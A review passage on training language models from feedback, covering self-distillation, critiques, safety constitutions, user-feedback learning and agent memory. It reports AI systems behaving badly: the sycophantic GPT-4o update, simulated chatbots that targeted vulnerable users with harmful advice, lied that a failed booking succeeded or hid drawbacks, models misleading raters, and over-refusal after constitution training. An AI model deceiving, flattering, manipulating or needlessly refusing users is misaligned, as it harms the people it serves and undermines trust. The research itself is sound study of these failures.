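These results come from 2022 chat models. Several methods from 2026 still use written principles, but show them to a copy of the model during training.

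### Learning the revision or predicting the comment

Song and colleagues developed two ways to train a model to do without comments. One, like the first stage of Constitutional AI, trains the model to give the revised answer in reply to the original question. How strongly the model learns from each revision depends on the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were right and all eight revisions are right, each revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the average reward of the revisions were subtracted instead, each would score zero and the model would learn nothing.

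The other method trains the model to predict the critic's comment on its attempt. Every failed attempt then provides text to learn from, and the model can later criticise its own work when no critic is available.

Song and colleagues report that both methods beat Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with others in its group, as CTRL does with comments. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that comment prediction scored lower than GRPO, averaging 39.13% against 39.58% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

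### Self-distillation from feedback

Learning from revisions requires the model to write a second answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The same model acts as both student and self-teacher, with no separate, stronger teacher model. The student sees only the task x and produces an attempt y. The self-teacher also sees a comment c, which might be a critic's feedback, an error message or a user's next message.

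The self-teacher reads the student's attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and, with the comment in its prompt, calculates how likely each possible next token is. It doesn't write anything itself. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers up to n, and the comment is "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities differ from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range, so training changes little else.

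Training reduces the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the attempt before token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)], is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. Each update treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the divergence by learning to ignore comments.

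Suppose the agent from the laptop example has found the largest folder and can either delete it or ask the owner, and that each choice is a single token. Without a comment, the student gives "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "ask" 0.3. With "ask before deleting files that have no backup" in the prompt, the self-teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.877 − 0.294 ≈ 0.58 nats

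where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Training moves probability from "delete" to "ask". When the student reaches 0.5 for each, the divergence has fallen to 0.22 nats, and at 0.2 and 0.8 it is zero. The agent then asks most of the time without any comment in its prompt.

GRPO would give every token in a failed attempt the same penalty, including the sensible steps before the deletion. SDPO gives each possible token its own score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the student's. In the example, the score is −1.25 for "delete" and +0.98 for "ask".

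Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems. Its success rate rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO, which reached GRPO's final level after a quarter as many attempts. SDPO's advantage was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weak model often can't work out from an error message what it should have written, so it can't teach itself much.

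The self-teacher also changes during training, because it shares the student's weights. When nothing slowed this change, training eventually broke down, and the best success rate was 36.1%. Freezing the self-teacher at its starting point gave a success rate of 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave rates as high as 50.6%.

### What makes a comment useful

SDPO's results depend heavily on what the self-teacher is given. In shorter runs on the same programming problems, the success rate reached 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with correct solutions from the model's other attempts instead, and 48.3% with both. Much of the gain therefore came from worked solutions as well as comments.

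Other researchers have found that raw feedback adds nothing or does harm. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 26.3% with feedback from running its code and 30.4% without it. The result varied widely between the three runs, but the model did worse with feedback in all of them. The feedback may have added little because the tests already gave a finely graded score. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), accuracy also fell when the self-teacher saw only raw feedback, but recovered once the self-teacher also had a written reflection on what had gone wrong. This fits the earlier finding that test results help a coding model more when it first explains them in words.

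SDPO has also worked less well for agents. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B on simulated customer service and on tasks across several apps. SDPO trailed GRPO by 2.3 points on customer service and 7.1 on the app tasks. When they also trained the model to predict how the environment would respond to its actions, it beat GRPO by 4.1 points on customer service and 3.6 on the app tasks. A tool's response describes what happened, but the agent has to work out what it should have done instead.

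A comment seems to help most when it follows the student's own reasoning. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems that it rarely solved. A larger model that could see a reference solution critiqued each attempt by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting the wrong ones. The student's accuracy reached 35.83% when the self-teacher's prompt contained these critiques, 30.56% when it contained the reference solution instead, and 19.72% with GRPO.

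A correct reference solution may take a different route from the student's or use different notation. The self-teacher then gives lower probabilities to the student's correct steps as well as its mistakes, and training discourages both. Even the comment "This step is correct" lowered the probabilities of correct steps when the critic didn't copy the step out. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) supports this explanation. The self-teacher's probabilities changed at the student's errors when its prompt contained a critique, but not when it contained a reference solution. Critiques that the model wrote itself produced most of the improvement over GRPO that better-informed critiques did.

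The size of Kara and Ersoy's gain is uncertain. They tested only 30 problems, so 5.27 points equals about one and a half problems, and they used the same problems to choose the best point in training. At the end of training, the lead over GRPO was about 8 points.

Developers can estimate whether a kind of comment will help before they train on it. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, measured how much better the self-teacher did than the student at the start, then trained the student and measured its final gain. They used six kinds of context, including error messages, general advice and other attempts. For Qwen3-8B on programming problems, the results lay close to a straight line:

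final gain ≈ 1.49 × initial lead − 0.3 points

The line accounts for about 95% of the variation. It predicts a gain of about 14.6 points when the self-teacher starts 10 points ahead. The gain can exceed the initial lead because the self-teacher improves too, though the lead and the gain were also measured with different sampling settings. For Olmo-3-7B the slope was 0.66, so the same lead predicts a gain of about 7 points. Developers would therefore need to fit the line again for each model family. He and colleagues tested only programming and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

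### Critiques compared with corrected actions

A comment can also be text that the agent learns to write. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested whether this works better than showing the agent the right action in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026). An expert model marked the wrong actions in each student's trajectories and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each one. Each training example included the mistake and a message saying that the action was wrong, and the student was trained to produce the critique, the correction or both. After training, the student worked without a critic and did not have to criticise itself.

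Zeng and colleagues tested four models of different sizes on airline and retail customer service and on web shopping. The table shows the average share of tasks the models completed.

| Training target for wrong actions | Customer service (%) | Web shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Corrected action, mistake removed | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Corrected action, mistake kept | 52.7 | 52.2 |
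| Critique only | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1 | 62.0 |

Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone for every model on both kinds of task, by 5.0 points on average. Training on both beat the usual method (the table's second row) by an average of 8.4 points. Much of that average comes from one small model, which gained 27.3 points on web shopping, but the other seven comparisons still averaged 5.6 points.

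A critique can teach more than a correction because it gives a reason that applies to other cases. In the laptop example, the corrected action is to ask the owner about one folder. The critique explains that the folder has no backup and the deletion can't be undone, a reason that would also apply to deleting a database with no backup.

The expert needed to know the task well. In the main tests, it could see the correct actions and the scoring criteria. When the expert lacked that information, the three smaller models' completion rate on customer-service tasks was 7.5 points lower on average, and two of them did worse than when they had trained on an informed expert's corrected actions. The largest model improved by training on its own critiques, by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on shopping, but it could also see the correct actions and scoring criteria while writing them.

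### Safety principles as comments

The experiments described since Constitutional AI measured task performance, not safety. The customer-service tests require agents to follow company rules, but compliance counts only as part of completing the task. A separate group of 2026 studies uses self-distillation for safety by putting written principles in the self-teacher's prompt. *PolicyAlign* (2026), for example, trains a model to match a copy of itself that has a written safety policy in its prompt.

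Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that this can make a model safer but much less useful. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images and text, to match a copy of itself that could see a safety constitution. The trained model's score on VLSBench, a safety test, rose from 68.63 to 99.46. On another set of questions, it scored 25 for helpfulness compared with the original model, where 50 means equally helpful. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why they are abusive, while the trained model said it couldn't help.

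The answers also became shorter and more alike. Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was repeating the constitution's wording and found very little overlap. They argue that the self-teacher becomes brief and cautious because a constitution mainly describes what to avoid. The usual form of the divergence then makes the problem worse, because it heavily penalises the student for anything to which the self-teacher assigns a low probability, which can include a careful explanation.

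GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded good answers, did better on the same two measures, reaching 100.00 on VLSBench and keeping helpfulness at 50.70. But on a third test, the GRPO-trained model's rate of answering safe requests fell from 94.98% to 51.79%, while the model trained with the constitution stayed at 96.59%. Each method made the model too cautious in a different way. Wen and colleagues report better results when they first train the self-teacher on a mixture of cautious and fully explained answers.

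In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the self-teacher one instruction for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, the second to prevent over-refusal. For harmful requests, the self-teacher's predictions differ from the student's mostly in the first ten tokens, where an answer might begin with "Sure" or "Here". Training can therefore change the decision to help or refuse without changing much of the model's later reasoning. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method balanced safety and reasoning ability better than training on a fixed set of refusals.

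Fu and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the instruction before training. They measured how often adding each one to the prompt turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, and found rates from 9% to 78%. Instructions with higher rates always led to less harmful models after training, with no matching rise in over-refusal. They tested only three instructions on each of three models, but the result resembles what He and colleagues found for programming, where a comment that did little in the prompt also did little in training.

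All these safety tests score answers to requests, so none of them shows that an agent trained this way would stop before deleting an irreplaceable folder.

### Why wrong comments get through

The formula for self-distillation contains the student's probabilities and the self-teacher's, but nothing that measures whether the comment is true. Suppose the laptop agent already asks with a probability of 0.7, and a critic wrongly writes that the folder has a backup. If the self-teacher now gives "ask" a probability of 0.2 and "delete" 0.8, the divergence is again 0.58 nats, so training moves the agent towards deletion as strongly as the correct comment moved it towards asking.

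*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating the feedback as "infallible". A wrong comment does damage only if it changes the self-teacher's probabilities, so a model that recognises an obvious error may learn little from it, but this doesn't protect the model from plausible errors. GRPO avoids this particular problem because its reward comes from checking the result.

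Lee and colleagues remove one part of the feedback at a time to see how much each part affects the update. If the whole update is too large, they reduce the influence of the parts that affect it most. This can prevent a single comment from destabilising training, but an influential comment may be right, and a wrong one may have too small an effect to trigger the limit. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes GATES, which trains on what several samples from the tutor agree on. This filters out the tutor's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones.

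In MulFeRL, when every attempt at a problem fails, a critic comments and the model tries again with the comment inserted into its reasoning. The weights change only if a separate automatic checker finds that at least one new attempt is correct, so a wrong comment usually wastes computation without teaching the model anything. Across the eight reasoning tests mentioned earlier, MulFeRL averaged 46.26%, compared with 38.83% for SDPO.

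Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, but safety usually depends on someone's judgement. *EOPSA* (2026) instructs its self-teacher that the model must refuse any request labelled "harmful". If a request is labelled "benign", the model must not refuse, add safety warnings or treat the request as potentially harmful. A harmful request mislabelled as benign would therefore train the model to comply. Even a correct label could cause problems. The laptop owner's request to free disk space is benign, but an agent trained on those instructions might become less likely to warn the owner about the missing backup.

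## Learning from the people who use the system

People who use a chat system comment on its work by replying to it. If someone writes "no, shorter", the reply shows what was wrong with the last answer and how to fix it. Developers can collect millions of such replies without paying anyone to write them, though nobody has checked whether the replies are right.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured how common these replies are in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% repeated a request with some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages contained feedback. Some of it was inaccurate, as when a user who had asked for an essay of 2,000 words complained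 "i said 2000 + word".

### Rewriting the answer after the user's reply

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). A model first reads a user's past messages and writes a persona, which is a list of up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics. When the user replies with feedback, the model rewrites its previous answer to follow it. The original answer and the rewrite form a training pair, with the rewrite marked as better.

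The model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which maximises the average of

ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺|x, p) / π₀(y⁺|x, p)) − ln(π(y⁻|x, p) / π₀(y⁻|x, p)) ] )

Here x is the conversation so far, p the persona, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model separates the two answers. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the bracket equals ln 4, and with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8. Because the persona is part of the prompt, the model can learn to give statistics only to users who want them.

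Many requests never receive a reply. For each of these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They had OpenAI's o3 model compare the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations held back from training. The table shows how often o3 preferred the Llama model's answer.

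| Training | Fit to persona (%) | Following instructions (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites made without the user's reply | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites made with the user's reply | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

The reply added 5.7 points and the persona 3.4, so most of the overall gain came without any information about the user. In a small study with ten human judges, the two RLHI models beat the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. In another experiment, the rewriting method trained a model on simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always pointed to a real error, so the experiment doesn't show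 how a mistaken user would affect the model.

The system discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original answer, and it drops pairs that seem to come from vague or poor requests. Without these filters, the rewriting method gained only 2.5 points in the user-based test, compared with about 23 with them. Jin and colleagues mention harmful feedback as one kind of noise in the data, and their rewriting prompt includes an instruction to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise". But they didn't run a safety benchmark or test the system with hostile users. The filters select for quality, and a reward model could give a high score to a well-written answer that is unsafe.

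### Scoring the original answer again

The rewrite is optional. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses SDPO, the self-distillation method from the previous section, to score the original answer again with the user's next message in the context. In one example, a user asks for an email and then writes "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone". The second scoring gives "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" much lower probabilities.

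The researchers used 14,000 WildChat conversations, which gave about 50,000 exchanges. An earlier project had selected these conversations because the users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The last column shows results from a separate run on conversations picked at random.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-8B after, random chats |
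|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Two versions of Olmo3-7B each gained less than two points on every test. The gains are modest, but they didn't come from copying ChatGPT, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered that model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

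Many follow-ups are unrelated to the previous answer and produce almost no update. If the user receives the email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the question barely changes the probability of any word in the email. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with colour maps of selected exchanges, not a count over the whole dataset. The run on random conversations gives some indirect support, since most scores held up. A change of topic sometimes slightly reinforced the previous answer.

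This protects the model from irrelevant replies but not from false or malicious ones, which can still be relevant to the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback, and suggest adding written principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply. They didn't test this and ran no dedicated safety benchmark. The score hardly changed on the closest test they ran, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

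The method also adapts quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new taste. This is convenient for an honest user, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way. If many people share the model, this could affect them too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines this threat from ordinary users who can only rate a model's answers.

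### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even when users are honest, training on their reactions makes a model safer only if they react well to safe behaviour. The laptop owner from the earlier example might give a thumbs-up after seeing 40 gigabytes free, then discover a week later that the research data is gone.

OpenAI had a large-scale failure of this kind in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

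The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

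The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, which were good. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to earn them, so the trial could easily miss the damage that training had caused. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

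Ratings from another company's users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or scripting all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

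### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Experimenters can't ethically train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see whether it learns to harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users instead. Another language model played each user and rated the chatbot's answers. The chatbot, usually Llama-3-8B, then trained on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, talked to more users, and trained again.

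The researchers created four situations, and the chatbot learned a different kind of bad behaviour in each:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- As a booking agent whose booking tool had failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about a risky action, it left out the drawbacks and so made them more likely to go ahead.
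- On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views.

The most worrying result came from the therapy conversations when only 2% of the users were susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else proper advice. Targeting gets the most approval, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, while advising everyone well would lose that of the 2%. In these tests, the susceptible users' background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result also held without these descriptions.

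Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely registered the change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Asking the trained model to reason before answering didn't help either. Its written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of the four situations was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are now old.

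Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) partly replicated the result in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* and found that it depends on the model and the situation. They trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in three of the four situations, leaving out the booking agent. Half the simulated users were susceptible. In the therapy conversations, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the advice and political conversations, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

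To find out why, the researchers made the advice conversations more like therapy step by step. Telling the models that they were therapists was enough to stop the larger ones from exploiting users more than the smaller ones did. The larger models exploited users less only when the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning, but they are also better at noticing when someone is seeking approval.

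Safety training offered some protection. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that lacked safety training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of the same size as those two did so little or not at all. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with five answers to each message. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer was more likely to enter their training data.

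The protection can also fail without warning. One 4-billion-parameter model treated both kinds of user alike for the first half of training, then came to exploit susceptible users more than the smallest models did. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked did not predict which models would become harmful. All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for today's largest models.

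### Filters, experts and rules

Williams and colleagues kept the users' ratings but had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from lying about the booking, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

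Adding ordinary safety examples did less, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the benchmark scores of models that were still harmful, which could make developers overconfident. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models to give true answers can reward deception that is harder to detect.

Developers could also give more weight to expert raters. GPT-4o's testers noticed a problem that didn't show up in users' ratings, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when user trials look good. Experts who rate other people's conversations are also harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But they can still be fooled. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead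 paid raters about factual and coding questions. Experts also cost money, which removes much of the appeal of learning from users.

A narrower option is to let users' corrections affect safety only when they report that the agent broke a stated rule. A reviewer can tell from the trajectory whether the agent deleted a folder without asking, whereas a thumbs-up might mean almost anything. Some guardrails, which are checks on what an agent may do, already adapt to occasional human corrections. Restricting corrections in this way would give a flattering agent no credit for being liked, but it depends on someone noticing the violation. The booking agent's users couldn't see that the tool had failed, so they would have had nothing to report until they got to the airport.

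## Lessons kept in memory and shared between agents

An agent can also learn by storing lessons in an external memory, with no change to its weights. Its output is then y = π([x; M(x)]), where M(x) is the set of stored lessons retrieved for task x. After each task, an automatic judge usually decides whether the agent succeeded, and a model writes a short lesson from the trajectory and the verdict. For the next task, software finds the most similar past tasks and puts their lessons in the prompt.

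To measure similarity, the software turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the tasks have little in common.

Some systems store whole trajectories instead of lessons, much as ATHENA showed its actor earlier safe and unsafe runs. But trajectories are long, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that agents tend to copy successful ones even when a small change in the situation makes the old steps wrong. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) found that short lessons helped more than raw trajectories on a simulated online shop.

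### Fixed and growing memories

Developers can fill the memory before anyone uses the agent. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) does this by extracting workflows (routines that recur across web tasks) from training examples, and it can also extract them from new tasks as the agent works. The method raised success rates by a relative 24.6% on Mind2Web and 51.1% on WebArena, two sets of web tasks. A relative gain of 51.1% would take a success rate of 20% to about 30%.

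A fixed memory suits an agent that works repeatedly in the same stable environment, because the effort of building it is spread over many later tasks, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out. Developers can also read all of it before release. A growing memory can pick up facts about an environment that nobody prepared for, but also mistakes.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a memory that starts empty and grows after every task. The same model does the task, judges the result and writes at most three lessons, which are strategies if the run succeeded and warnings if it failed. In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent read only the list of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a stored hint to check the full history, it found the right one.

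The table shows the share of tasks completed, except for Mind2Web, where it shows the share of correct steps on unfamiliar kinds of website.

| Benchmark | Model | No memory (%) | Agent Workflow Memory (%) | ReasoningBank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 684 web tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
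| SWE-Bench-Verified, 500 software bugs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | – | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | – | 57.4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 34.4 | 38.1 |

Both memories added and fetched entries in the same way in these tests, so the comparison mainly reflects what they stored. The gains on Mind2Web are less useful than they look, because no method completed more than 5.1% of whole tasks there.

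Adding lessons from failures to ReasoningBank improved results modestly. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both, a further gain of about six tasks. Agent Workflow Memory's success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when failed runs were added. A workflow extracted from a failed run may repeat the failure, whereas ReasoningBank prompts the model to identify what went wrong and how to prevent it.

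The success rate on the shopping tasks fell steadily as the software fetched lessons from more past tasks for the prompt, from 49.7% with one past task to 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons introduced conflicts or noise.

The judge was right 72.7% of the time. The researchers simulated judges of different accuracy and found similar results between 70% and 90%, so the method still works when a fair number of verdicts are wrong. But the judge checks only whether the agent did what the user asked. In the laptop example, it would probably label the deletion a success, and the agent might store "delete the largest folder first" as a proven strategy. Ouyang and colleagues measured only task performance, which doesn't show whether the stored lessons make the agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues found that even harmless lessons can raise compliance with harmful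 requests.

### Lessons written from known answers

A critic can write more reliable lessons if it knows the right answers. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, had an agent answer labelled questions and then gave a critic the correct answers. The critic stated the right answer and whether the agent had given it, explained the case, and drew a more general lesson. It had to state the answer first because critics sometimes kept their wrong beliefs even after seeing the correct answer.

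For a new question, the software fetches the five most similar cases with their critiques and adds a summary of all the critiques, usually a list of advice. Across six models and seven sets of questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points compared with using no memory. Fetching similar questions with only their answers raised it by 3.5 points, so the critiques contributed more than half of the gain.

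The critiques helped more when the questions had more in common. The agents improved most at predicting a person's taste in games, books or films, where a few earlier choices reveal a pattern. On technical medical statements, three of the six models did slightly worse with the critiques than without any memory, probably because knowing one medical fact rarely helps with another. Each of these tasks requires a single answer, so the study does not show that the critiques would help an agent through a long task.

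### Sharing between models

A stored lesson is ordinary text that any model can read, but it may not suit a model other than the one that wrote it. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the small Qwen2.5-7B lessons from the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 42.7% to 34.1%. On competition mathematics it fell from 52.2% to 50.6%, while lessons from the model's own runs raised it to 60.0%. The researchers attribute the drops to lessons mixing facts about the task with the habits of the model that produced them.

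MemCollab therefore has both models attempt the same problem. The stronger model compares a preferred attempt, normally a correct one, with the other and writes a rule of the form "enforce this, avoid that". The memory stores only these rules, not the problems or solutions. With this memory, the small model reached 74.4% on HumanEval and 67.0% on mathematics. Much of the benefit came from comparing attempts, even when they were all from the same model. With a memory built from comparing its own attempts, the small model still reached 73.3% on HumanEval, though only 58.4% on mathematics. Chang and colleagues also report gains from pairing Qwen with Llama, a different model family, but all the models are now old.

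*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents pool what they learn while each keeps its own memory. Before an agent contributes a lesson, the system removes the original task, the final answer and the full trajectory. A lesson from a failure describes the strategy that failed, not the wrong answer. These deletions limit what other agents can see but don't guarantee privacy. The system merges a new lesson with an existing one only if the two are similar enough and no other existing lesson matches almost as well.

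XferAgent also records how agents fared after reading each lesson. If other agents had a lesson in their prompts for n tasks and their scores on those tasks add up to z, its shared score is

s = (z + κu₀) / (n + κ)

where u₀ is the score of an untried lesson and κ sets how slowly evidence changes it. With u₀ = 0.5 and κ = 2, a lesson present for seven successes in eight tasks scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8. An agent then starts from 0.8 in place of u₀ and applies the same formula to its own results. If it fails three times with the lesson, the score drops to (0 + 2 × 0.8)/(3 + 2) = 0.32. The score is only a rough guide, since every lesson in the prompt gets credit for a success, including any that the agent ignored.

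On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, XferAgent raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, from 48.17% to 52.16%. Five other memory systems lowered it, including ReasoningBank, which scored 46.18%. With Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy rose from 27.57% to 29.57%. The success rate on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, rose from 84.7% to 88.7%, but two rival systems reached 88.3%. On 60 programming tasks, the gain of 3.3 percentage points came from solving only two more tasks.

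Shared lessons seem to have mattered more than the agent's own. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.83% with shared lessons alone and 46.84% with only its own. The paper concludes that the agent's own lessons contributed more, but these figures don't support that.

Li and colleagues also tested transfer between SmolAgents and OWL, two software frameworks for running a model as an agent. Accuracy on 60 new questions, averaged over three difficulty levels, rose from 40.4% with two contributing agents to 55.0% with eight. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiment did not test transfer between model families. The larger groups had also practised on more questions, which may explain the gain, rather than the number or variety of agents.

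Small tests like these are noisy. In another experiment with 45 questions, accuracy fell by up to 11 points when the researchers changed two settings that turned out not to affect which lessons the agent received.

### Sharing between users

When agents serve different people, a lesson may contain one user's preferences as well as a useful procedure. Two programmers might test their code the same way but name their variables differently. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ShareMem to share the procedure without the preference. Before a lesson is shared, a model replaces its personal details with a general description and a note about which preference to look up. The receiving agent looks up that preference in its own user's records and cannot search anyone else's.

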